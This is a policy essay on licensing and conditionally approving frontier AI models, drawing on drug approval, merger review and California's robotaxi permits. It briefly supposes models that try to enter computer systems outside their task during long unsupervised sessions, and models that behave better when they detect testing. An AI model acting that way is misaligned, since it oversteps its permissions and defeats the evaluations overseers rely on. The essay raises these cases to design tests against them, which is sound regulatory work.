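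Bard launched on 13 July, about a month late. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored people's data, and had let users stop it from reviewing their conversations. Google also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. Outsiders learned little about how Google and the DPC had settled their differences, and CPO Magazine noted that the impact assessment Google reportedly handed over was not public. The delay led Google to change the product but did not settle whether it had followed the law in building the model. In September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google had carried out any assessment the law required for PaLM 2, the model behind Bard.

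Meta's delay was much longer. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 26 June. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators work together, for a formal opinion on how the law applies to AI models. The board gave its opinion in December. Meta then revised its proposal and set a new starting date of 27 May 2025, eleven months later than originally planned.

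Before that date, Meta made its objection form easier to use, gave people more notice, and updated its risk assessments, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's outputs. The DPC required a follow-up report, due in October 2025.

Meta announced the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI, on 20 March 2025, nine months after the pause, as ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reported. The European version could not generate or edit images, and Meta had not trained it on EU users' data, according to Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations*. Meta could therefore launch the chatbot without settling the dispute over training, and it might have been able to do so sooner. It blamed Europe's complex regulations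 for the wait, but it probably chose part of the delay itself.

Meta and the DPC also described the pause differently. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Meta expressed disappointment at "the request" from the DPC to delay training. The DPC said it had communicated its concerns and Meta had then informed it of a plan to pause. To challenge such a delay in court, a company would first have to show that the regulator had made a decision.

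A regulator can let a deployment go ahead without approving it. LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it would start training AI on its members' data in early November. After the DPC raised questions, LinkedIn reduced the data it would use, added filters for sensitive material and strengthened protections for under-18s. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) says that the regulator "has not approved, or found compliant" the training, but saw no need to intervene further for the time being. LinkedIn had given the DPC about seven months' notice, compared with Google's one month, and made its changes without the last-minute pause that Google and Meta needed.

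The DPC could get results without a clock because it had stronger powers it could use if needed. EU privacy law lets it order a company to stop using people's data and fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The changes were also fairly cheap, consisting of notices, forms, filters and paperwork. We can't tell from these cases whether a company would respond the same way to a question if answering honestly might mean giving up a model it had spent billions on.

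### Telling an honest request from a stalling one

A useful request identifies what is missing and what answer would be good enough. On 15 June 2023, two days after news of Bard's delay broke, the ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, sent Google a numbered list of requests. It asked for impact assessments, the sources of personal data used to train PaLM 2, the number of complaints Google had received and any assessment of whether children were likely to use Bard. It gave Google three weeks to respond and warned that it might follow up with a formal notice, which it would be an offence to ignore. Bard had been available in Britain since March, so the ICO couldn't use a delayed launch as leverage and had to rely on its legal powers. Google could check that it had answered every item on the list, but not whether its answers would satisfy the ICO.

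An AI regulator could fill that gap by setting a pass mark. For example, it could ask for a hundred week-long runs with no more than two attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer would then know what to do and could judge whether it is likely to pass. Without a pass mark, the regulator could reject any answer to a general request to show that the model is safe over long periods.

Limiting the number of rounds of questions also helps. Drug companies know roughly when the agency's questions will come. In 2026, the US Department of Justice started offering merging companies an "Expedited Consideration" process, in which they first hand over documents on the issues most likely to decide the case. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue with a full review. Even this process doesn't guarantee an end to the review. A strict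 limit on rounds would also need an exception for dangers revealed by an applicant's answers, or applicants would withhold their most damaging information until the last round.

Regulators are less likely to delay reviews if they have to publish how long they take and why. CFIUS must explain itself to Congress if it takes more than ten working days on average to comment on draft notices or to accept final ones. In 2025 it averaged 5.35 and 3.44 days, respectively. A similar rule could require an AI regulator to publish how long it stopped each review clock and for which question. The regulator should also report calendar time. Clifford Chance points out that CFIUS's review times count only the days when the legal clock was running, and a government shutdown stopped that clock from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

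The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator never decides. In EU merger law, a deal counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. This discourages officials from forgetting about a case, but it also gives them a reason to suspend the clock or prolong the talks before the clock starts. Approval by silence would be reckless for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Silence could instead count as a refusal that the developer can challenge in court and that a named official must explain. Or the developer could be allowed to release the model only for the uses its evidence already covers, such as sessions of up to eight hours. Either rule would make an indefinite delay harder to hide while keeping an untested model off general sale.

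### When the developer stalls

Applicants also delay their answers strategically. If the review clock keeps running while they respond, a late answer leaves officials fewer days to study it, which is a good reason to let officials stop the clock. But stopping the clock doesn't protect them from an answer that is too long. If a developer sends 40,000 pages when the regulator has 30 days left, officials may not find the important test result in time. AI developers can produce such documents more cheaply than any earlier industry because their own models can write them.

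A regulator can require a short summary, signed by a senior executive, that cites the evidence for each claim. It can also keep the clock stopped until it accepts that the answer is complete. Officials could abuse this second rule by repeatedly finding an answer incomplete, so they should have a few days at most to object and should have to list what is missing.

Short notice also puts pressure on officials, because once a company has set a launch date, a regulator without documents must either delay the product publicly or let it through unexamined. Google put the DPC in this position with Bard, whether or not Google meant to, and the DPC chose to delay the product. The US committee has a firmer remedy, since it can reject a notice if companies don't answer its follow-up questions.

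Penalties for false answers need to apply even when the applicant withdraws. The European Commission fined Kingspan, a building materials company, €40 million for giving incorrect and misleading information in a merger review, although Kingspan had abandoned the deal. Otherwise, a company could give false answers and avoid a penalty by withdrawing if officials noticed.

Withdrawing an application may also leave the danger in place. CFIUS responds by attaching terms to withdrawals. Among deals filed in 2025, it signed safeguard agreements covering two that the companies had abandoned, and the Treasury imposed conditions on five others until the companies had finished unwinding them. An AI developer that withdraws its application can still run the model internally, so a regulator with similar powers could refuse to accept the withdrawal unless the developer limits what the model may do there.

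## Approval with conditions and required safeguards

Approving a model with conditions lets people use it before the evidence is complete, but the regulator loses the pressure that a delayed approval puts on the developer. Whether the developer ever supplies the missing evidence then depends a good deal on how the regulator wrote the condition.

### The parts of a condition

A complete condition has five parts: a duty, a measure of success, a deadline, the evidence the developer owes, and a default, which is what happens if the developer doesn't meet the duty. Suppose a regulator approves a model whose longest unsupervised test ran eight hours, on condition that the developer "continues to study long sessions". This condition contains only a duty. The developer could comply by asking one engineer to look into it, and could never fail or be late because there is no measure of success or deadline.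 If the study went badly, only the developer would know, and the regulator would have to start a new case to act.

Drug regulators write more detailed conditions. In the EU, a conditional authorisation must specify which studies the company must complete and by when, and PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* notes that these requirements are public. Anyone can see when a company is late. In the United States, the trade publication RAPS reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can set enrolment targets for a follow-up trial, agree on its design with the company and set a completion date.

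### Conditions that could attach to an AI model

Most conditions for an AI model would fall into five groups. The examples here are invented.

| Type of condition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Outside testers get past the weapons safeguards in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Attackers find new methods after the test |
| Monitoring | The developer screens every session longer than an hour | Screening finds only what it looks for, and users lose privacy |
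| Incident reporting | The developer reports any break-in within 72 hours | The developer must notice the break-in and decide that it counts |
| Further testing | The developer finishes week-long tests within 60 days | A newer model may be on sale before the results arrive |
| Expiry unless renewed | Permission ends after a year | Officials must review every model every year |

A regulator can check safeguards before launch, but the other conditions require it to keep monitoring afterwards, which is itself difficult. The US government has already set conditions for one frontier model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

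Conditions can work against each other. If a developer loses its permission after three reported incidents, it has a reason to monitor less closely. The regulator can reduce this by punishing a failure to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself. Expiry differs from the other conditions because it takes effect by default, and a regulator can use it to back up any of them.

### Permission that lapses and permission that stands

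The EU and the United States both let patients have promising drugs before the evidence is complete, but they have opposite defaults for whether approval continues. Under a European Commission (2006) regulation, a conditional marketing authorisation expires after one year unless it is renewed. The company must apply for renewal six months before the authorisation expires, so its first application is due about six months after approval. Each year a committee of the European Medicines Agency reviews the new data and recommends renewing the authorisation, letting it end or replacing it with a standard one, according to BioPharm International.

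American accelerated approval has no such expiry date and lasts until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. The FDA created it in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, for serious diseases with few treatments. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

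The default matters more than the other parts of a condition because it determines who has to act. Under a standing permission, the product stays on sale if officials do nothing, and the regulator's cost of acting, K, includes building a case and defending it at a hearing. Under a permission that lapses, the product comes off the market if officials do nothing. A developer that sends no evidence should then expect to lose its permission, even if it thinks the regulator is timid.

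The default also changes who gains from delay. Suppose a product earns a company $10 million a month, and a legal fight would last 30 months and cost $20 million. If the permission stays in force, the company would earn $300 million during the fight, so fighting is profitable even if the company is certain to lose. If the permission has already lapsed, the company earns nothing from the product during the fight.

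Unclear evidence favours the company when an approval lasts until the regulator withdraws it, and the regulator when the approval expires unless renewed. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a liver drug, in 2016. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that confirmatory trials failed in 2024 to show that the drug reduced deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials looked better. Some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the maker to withdraw Ocaliva, which it did. Under the European default, the drug could have stayed on sale after the 2024 results only if an official had renewed its approval on that evidence.

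Even when permissions lapse by default, officials can renew them every year without looking hard at the evidence. Letting a permission expire may also be as unpopular as revoking it. In 2025, after several patients had died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Parents of children with the disease protested, as they would have if the approval had expired, and the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk.

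A strict deadline can also remove a useful product. Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* cites antibiotics approved for inhaled anthrax, which lack a confirmatory trial because there are hardly any patients to study. Some of Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees opposed automatic expiry because it would take this kind of judgement away from the FDA. Their paper instead suggests periodic reviews for the groups of drugs with the most doubtful evidence, partly because the FDA doesn't have enough staff to review them all.

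### The record of accelerated approval

The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021. By the end of 2021, it had converted 139 of these (50%) to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Another 32 (12%) had been withdrawn, and the remaining 107, many of them recent, were still pending. Approvals granted before 2012 and later withdrawn had lasted a median of about ten years, roughly three times the median time to conversion.

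In 2022 a government inspector found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Citeline reported the FDA's defence that only 6% of approvals at least ten years old were still on the market without confirmation. Both figures can be right, since most cases do get settled, but patients may take an ineffective drug for years beforehand.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. Among the 46 granted more than five years earlier, confirmatory trials had shown that 43% helped patients live longer or better, as The ASCO Post reported, and that 41% did not. The other 15% had no results yet. Companies had withdrawn 22% of the 46, 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, and the remaining 63% had full approval.

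The gap between the 63% and the 43% means that at least nine of these approvals became permanent without proof that patients lived longer or better. The FDA can allow this because it accepts some surrogate measures as confirmation, and 60% of all 48 conversions in the study relied on them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by letting a developer meet a condition with a slightly longer version of a test the model had already passed.

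*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that the time to withdraw a drug without benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. Some of that improvement is probably not real, because the study could not include the slowest withdrawals among the later approvals. A drug approved in 2017, for example, could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time of the study. The time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

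More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined cancer drugs approved on trials without a comparison group. In the United States, 18 of the 67 such drugs awaiting confirmation (27%) had passed their deadlines. In China, which has a similar scheme, 4 of 78 had passed theirs, but companies had withdrawn only two drugs.

Missing a deadline for evidence is also a sign that a drug may be less beneficial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. This may be partly because researchers can detect a large benefit more quickly. The finding still supports making permission lapse when evidence is late, since the late drugs are less promising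 on average.

### Makena

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. According to Fortune (2023), the approval relied on a small study. The company had to run another trial, which found no benefit. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company asked for a hearing.

The hearing took place in October 2022, two years after the proposal. The FDA's drug centre, members of the public and Covis, which by then owned Makena, gave presentations, and a committee of advisers voted. According to the FDA, the official in charge then wrote a report, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond. On 6 April the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena and eight generic versions, effective immediately. The drug's known side effects included blood clots and depression, and women had been able to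 buy it for twelve years, including the 30 months after FDA staff proposed removing it.

Fortune described the withdrawal of Makena as the first time the FDA had forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In 2011, after an 11-month dispute, the agency had withdrawn approval of the cancer drug Avastin only for breast cancer. Companies usually withdraw a drug once the FDA makes clear that it will act, and they have appealed only three times. Because the companies did give up their approvals, this record is better evidence of a credible threat than a power that nobody has ever used. However, the Makena case shows how much a company can gain by refusing to withdraw its drug.

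### What the 2022 reform changed

In late 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which let the FDA require companies to start a confirmatory trial before approval. FDA rules had said that a trial should be under way, but the agency could not insist on it. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, an FDA official, told a conference covered by RAPS that if a company met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no". Starting early also makes it easier to find volunteers, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can buy the drug.

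The law created a faster procedure for withdrawals and requires companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Accelerated approval* that the FDA proposed guidance in January 2025 on when a trial counts as under way. Under the proposal, a company would need a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and a trial that has started enrolling patients.

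There are signs of improvement, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. But the FDA had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress acted, and most of the withdrawals were voluntary. Only one company has fought a withdrawal under the new procedure. The FDA removed its drug, Pepaxto, seven months after first proposing to, much faster than with Makena but only four months faster than with Avastin.

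### A model condition for week-long sessions

For the developer whose longest test ran eight hours, a regulator might write the following condition:

- Duty: the developer may sell unsupervised sessions of up to a week, and must test how the model behaves in them.
- Measure of success: in 473 week-long runs, on tasks the regulator chooses, the model tries to enter a computer system outside its task no more than once.
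- Deadline: the developer submits the results within 60 days of launch.
- Evidence: it submits logs of every run, including any it abandoned, and a short summary signed by a senior executive.
- Default: on day 90 the limit returns to eight hours unless the regulator has confirmed in writing that the model passed. If the developer submitted everything on time and the regulator has not decided, the longer limit continues for 30 more days, once.

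The odd number of runs comes from statistics. If the model misbehaves in a share r of runs, its chance of passing a test of n runs with at most one failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ + n × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

In a test of 473 runs that allows one failure, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time would pass about 5% of the time, while one that misbehaves 0.1% of the time would pass about 92% of the time. A smaller test is much less informative. If the regulator asked for 100 runs and allowed two failures, a model that misbehaved in 3% of runs would pass about 42% of the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble customers' use of the model. They would be of little use if the model behaved better whenever it detected that it was being tested.

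The developer would probably dispute what counts as trying to enter a system. A model might request a public web page that turns out to need a password. The two sides should agree on examples before launch, while the developer still wants the regulator's approval. A developer that failed the test might also blame bad luck and ask for a second one. The request is reasonable, but if it were granted, a model with a 1% failure rate would have about a 10% chance of getting through, up from 5%. Customers who relied on week-long sessions would object to losing them on day 90. The condition gives no say to the owners of the systems that the model might break into, although they have the most at stake.

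The tests would take 79,464 hours of running time. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, that is about $1.6 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. If week-long sessions bring in more than that, the developer has good reason to run the tests, because without them it will almost certainly lose the sessions. But fixing a fault the tests reveal might cost far more, and the developer may then prefer to keep the eight-hour limit.

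Enforcement mainly requires skilled staff. If officials read the logs of 50 runs and each takes two days, they need 100 working days. There are only about 21 working days between day 60 and day 90, so the regulator needs five qualified people for one condition on one model. The default takes little effort to apply. To change it, the developer would have to go to court and challenge a limit that matches its own evidence.

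### Proposals to license frontier AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed an early, detailed plan for conditional approval of frontier AI, based mainly on how the US certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions of its release and the safety measures it needed afterwards. According to the paper, nobody yet had a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them.

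That is still a serious obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, warned that the evaluation methods, the measures for loss of control and the supply of certified assessors did not yet exist. It worried that Congress might override state AI laws before the federal system meant to replace them was ready.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that American law would allow a licensing system modelled on those for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, even if courts decide that the constitutional right to free speech protects AI models. Congress would probably have to create it. In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed with Lawfare why the president lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory. That month, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering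 an order under which models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The order Trump signed in June was voluntary.

Some proposals would have computer chips enforce the expiry of licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar suggestion and points out that an authority could revoke a licence by not renewing it. The chip would enforce the expiry even if officials were reluctant to. But stopping or slowing the whole chip would be a blunt way to limit one risky use, and a fault at the licensing office could interrupt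 services whose operators had done nothing wrong.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, set time limits on the government's restrictions instead. Under the July 2026 version, which its sponsor has since revised, an emergency order restricting a model would have lapsed after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). The government could have renewed a final order only by making a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from restrictions that are no longer justified, but officials would have to prove the danger again every three months, while the developer could wait for the order to lapse.

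### How well the comparison with medicines holds

Conditional approval is meant to avoid the kind of FDA delays that opponents of licensing often cite. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the agency approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. It cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. This is a strong argument against a regulator that keeps a useful model off the market until the evidence is perfect, but a weaker one against conditional approval. Merck credits accelerated approval with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life by 2022.

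The Cato Institute (2026) raises a different objection, that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. They could do this just as well with conditions as with refusals. A published pass mark that applies to every similar model would make this harder, which is another reason to specify the measure of success in advance.

Early approval on limited evidence is also easier to justify for medicines than for AI models. Accelerated approval is for patients with serious illnesses and few other treatments, and they take much of the risk themselves. Most customers for a new AI model could keep using the previous one, and the new model might harm many people who never agreed to use it. The case for early approval would be stronger for a model that does something valuable that no existing model can do.

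AI developers also release new products much faster than drug companies. A confirmatory trial that takes three years is still useful if doctors will prescribe the drug for another twenty, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A developer could leave its tests unfinished and move its customers to a successor with a new set of conditions. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to consider the next model until the developer has finished the tests required for the last one. The developer would then be waiting for permission again and would lose money each day the evidence was late.

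## Restricted and staged availability

Staged availability puts a developer in that position from the start, because the developer must produce evidence to reach the rest of the market. The regulator can limit the first stage in six main ways, and can loosen or tighten each limit separately.

| Dial | Cautious setting | Open setting | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 50 companies | Unlimited | A customer resells access to thousands of others |
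| Type of user | Vetted security firms | Anyone with a payment card | Attackers steal a vetted firm's account |
| Place | One country | Worldwide | Users disguise their location |
| Permitted uses | Finding faults in the customer's own software | Any lawful use | Users lie about what they are doing |
| Capabilities | Eight-hour sessions without internet access | Week-long sessions with it | Users start a new session when the old one ends |
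| Form of access | Hosted on the developer's servers | Downloadable weights | Someone steals the weights |

The US government limited the number and type of users when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer. The form of access matters most, because a developer that hosts its model can change the other five settings at any time and can see how customers use it. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back or enforce the other limits, so downloads should normally be the last form of access a regulator allows.

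Restrictions also can't be more precise than the developer's controls allow. When the government restricted foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. A regulator could reduce the risk of a wider shutdown by checking before launch that the developer can cut off one country or one feature without affecting the rest.

### Why a small release can be better than none

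Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is harmful. Releasing it to everyone would be worth 10 if it is safe and would cost 200 if it is harmful. The expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

so a regulator that can only say yes or no refuses the model, although it is probably safe.

Now suppose the regulator can first release the model to 5% of users for a few months. If the benefits and the harm both shrink in proportion, this stage costs 0.55 on average. If the model is harmful, there is an 80% chance that the first stage reveals it, and the regulator then stops the release. Otherwise everyone gets the model. The full release is now worth

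0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 5,

which leaves 4.45 after subtracting the cost of the first stage.

If d is the chance that the first stage reveals a harmful model, staging is better than refusing when

−0.55 + 9 − 20 × (1 − d) > 0,

which means that d must be above about 58%. If d is below 55%, even a first stage without any incidents would not justify a full release, and the regulator would have exposed the first users to the risk for nothing.

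The chance of finding harm depends on how many people use the model. Suppose it would eventually have ten million users and, if harmful, would cause an average of one unmistakable incident per 300,000 users. The chance that a harmful model causes at least one incident among N users is then about 1 − e^(−N/300,000).

| Share of users in the first stage | Chance of revealing a harmful model | Average cost of the stage | Overall value |
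|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.55 | 4.67 |
| 10% | 96% | 1.10 | 7.19 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.77 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5.50 | 3.50 |

With these figures, the best first stage would include about 12% of users. A 1% release looks the most cautious, but it would expose 100,000 people to the model and provide so little evidence that the regulator should still refuse to expand the release.

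Staging also delays the full release. If the model will be obsolete in a year and the first stage lasts three months, the full release is worth a quarter less, which reduces the total in the original example from 4.45 to 3.20. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would lead the regulator to stop some safe models.

### When a small release does not help

The argument fails if the harm does not shrink when fewer people have access. Suppose the danger is that someone will use the model to make a weapon, and the first 5% of users would include a person willing to do so. The first stage then brings 5% of the benefit but all of the harm, for an average loss of 19.55. Releasing the model to everyone afterwards could add at most 9, even if the first stage always revealed the danger.

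When the risk is that attackers will misuse a model, a regulator should limit who can use it as well as how many people can. But the regulator may learn little about that risk from watching trusted users. Fifty vetted security companies, for example, are unlikely to attack anyone, so their use won't reveal much about what attackers would do. Before widening access, the regulator would need people to imitate attackers under controlled conditions.

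Some harms also appear only after the first stage ends. A three-month stage will probably miss a fault that takes a year to appear, or one that arises only when millions of copies of the model interact. A longer first stage helps with slow harms, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

Officials must also be willing to stop a release when they find a problem. If the first stage reveals 80% of harmful models but officials act on only 70% of those discoveries, they stop 56% of harmful models, and refusing at the outset would have been better. Refusing a wider release is probably easier than withdrawing a model, because the people who would lose out have not started using it. That advantage shrinks as the early stages grow and more businesses come to depend on the model.

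### Economic models of learning after approval

Economists have studied more general versions of this problem. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Before launch, the company pays for tests whose results are public. After launch, evidence continues to arrive at no direct cost, but a bad product harms society for as long as it stays on sale. The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw the product.

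The best policy for society uses three levels of confidence that the product is good. Testing should stop if confidence falls to the lowest level, and the product should go on sale if confidence reaches the highest. Once on sale, it should stay there unless confidence falls to the middle level. In the example above, a full release breaks even when the regulator is 95.2% sure that the model is safe. The regulator might therefore require 98% before launch but withdraw the model only at 93% (both figures are invented). The regulator can accept less confidence after launch because use of the product produces evidence, which would stop if the product were withdrawn, so a regulator that leaves a doubtful product on the market is not necessarily weak.

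How strict the regulator should be in practice depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues recommend keeping to the ideal standards and making the company pay for some of the harm. Without liability, the company would spend too long testing poor prospects, since it would profit from a success without bearing the cost of a failure. If the benefit to others is large, the company has too little reason to test, and liability makes this worse. The regulator should then drop liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal. Some evidence suggests that liability discourages innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

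A threat of withdrawal can also change what a company does before launch. Henry and colleagues find that, if testing is cheap, a company facing withdrawal launches later than one that liability would drive from the market at the same point. The company facing withdrawal gathers more favorable evidence first, so it can expect to stay on the market for longer. However, this finding assumes that the regulator is committed to its withdrawal standard. A developer that expects officials to hesitate has less reason to do the extra tests. Henry and colleagues also treat launch as all or nothing, so a regulator cannot use their results to decide how large a first stage should be.

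Keeping a decision open to change is not always best for a regulator. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and produce evidence only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should commit not to reconsider its decision.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, look at adoption across a whole economy. They assume that a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and that society learns about the danger over time. The best path is gradual adoption that usually starts slowly and then speeds up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A technology that improves quickly can do more damage later,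 so it is more valuable to learn about the danger first.

In this economic model, companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the tentative policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. This supports limiting what an AI model may be used for, as well as how many people may use it. A regulator could, for example, allow a model to write advertisements before allowing it to run a power station.

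Gans responds that the case for delay depends on how society learns. If it learns by using AI, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. The value of staged release also depends on where evidence comes from. If evidence comes only with time, for instance from outside research, a regulator learns no more from a release to 5% of users than from waiting, but it learns nothing by waiting if only use produces evidence. Evidence about frontier models comes both with time and from use, so a regulator has to ask which kind would settle its doubt. For example, researchers can run week-long sessions in a laboratory, but they can't easily predict everything that customers will ask a model to do.

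### California's permits for driverless cars

California has the most developed system of staged release for an AI product, the self-driving vehicle. A company must first test its vehicles with a safety driver, then test them without one, and then apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy them commercially. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) counted 31 companies testing with drivers, six with permission to test without them and only three with permission to deploy.

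The mileage requirement can catch only common faults. A car that caused a serious crash once every 17,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. The required tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a driverless car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone, and officials have to learn about rare dangers after deployment.

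A deployment permit also covers only the conditions that the company has described. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* regulation, the company needs approval before it adds a new area or type of road, raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or changes their hours of operation. It must update its safety case and, for ordinary cars, complete at least 25,000 miles of tests. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles.

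Robotaxi companies must meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission separately from those of the DMV, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). When the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory, the company still needed the commission's approval to operate in San Diego.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, having concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown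 officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this.

Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect sent it back to the first stage. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The suspension was not the only cause, but it showed companies that the DMV will use its severe powers against a large manufacturer.

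The DMV had tried a milder measure two months earlier, in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV's regulations did not yet provide for such restrictions, so it relied on a request. Cruise had good reason to accept because the DMV could suspend its permits.

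### Restrictions instead of suspension

The 2026 rules turned such requests into formal powers. The California DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, keep its cars off certain types of road or out of certain weather, limit their speed, or require a person in each car. The DMV said it wanted "greater discretion" to respond to incidents that did not require a full suspension or revocation. It did not mention Cruise, though it held its first workshops on the rules in 2023.

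A restriction might not have been the right response to Cruise anyway. Under the California DMV rules, a company gets a restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. That works badly if officials have just concluded that the company misled them.

The rules normally require 30 days' notice, but the DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A deployment permit has no expiry date, so it normally continues unless officials act. Once they restrict it, the company must satisfy them that it has dealt with the problem before they lift the restriction.

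The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. It updated its software and began returning to freeways in late July, starting with Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

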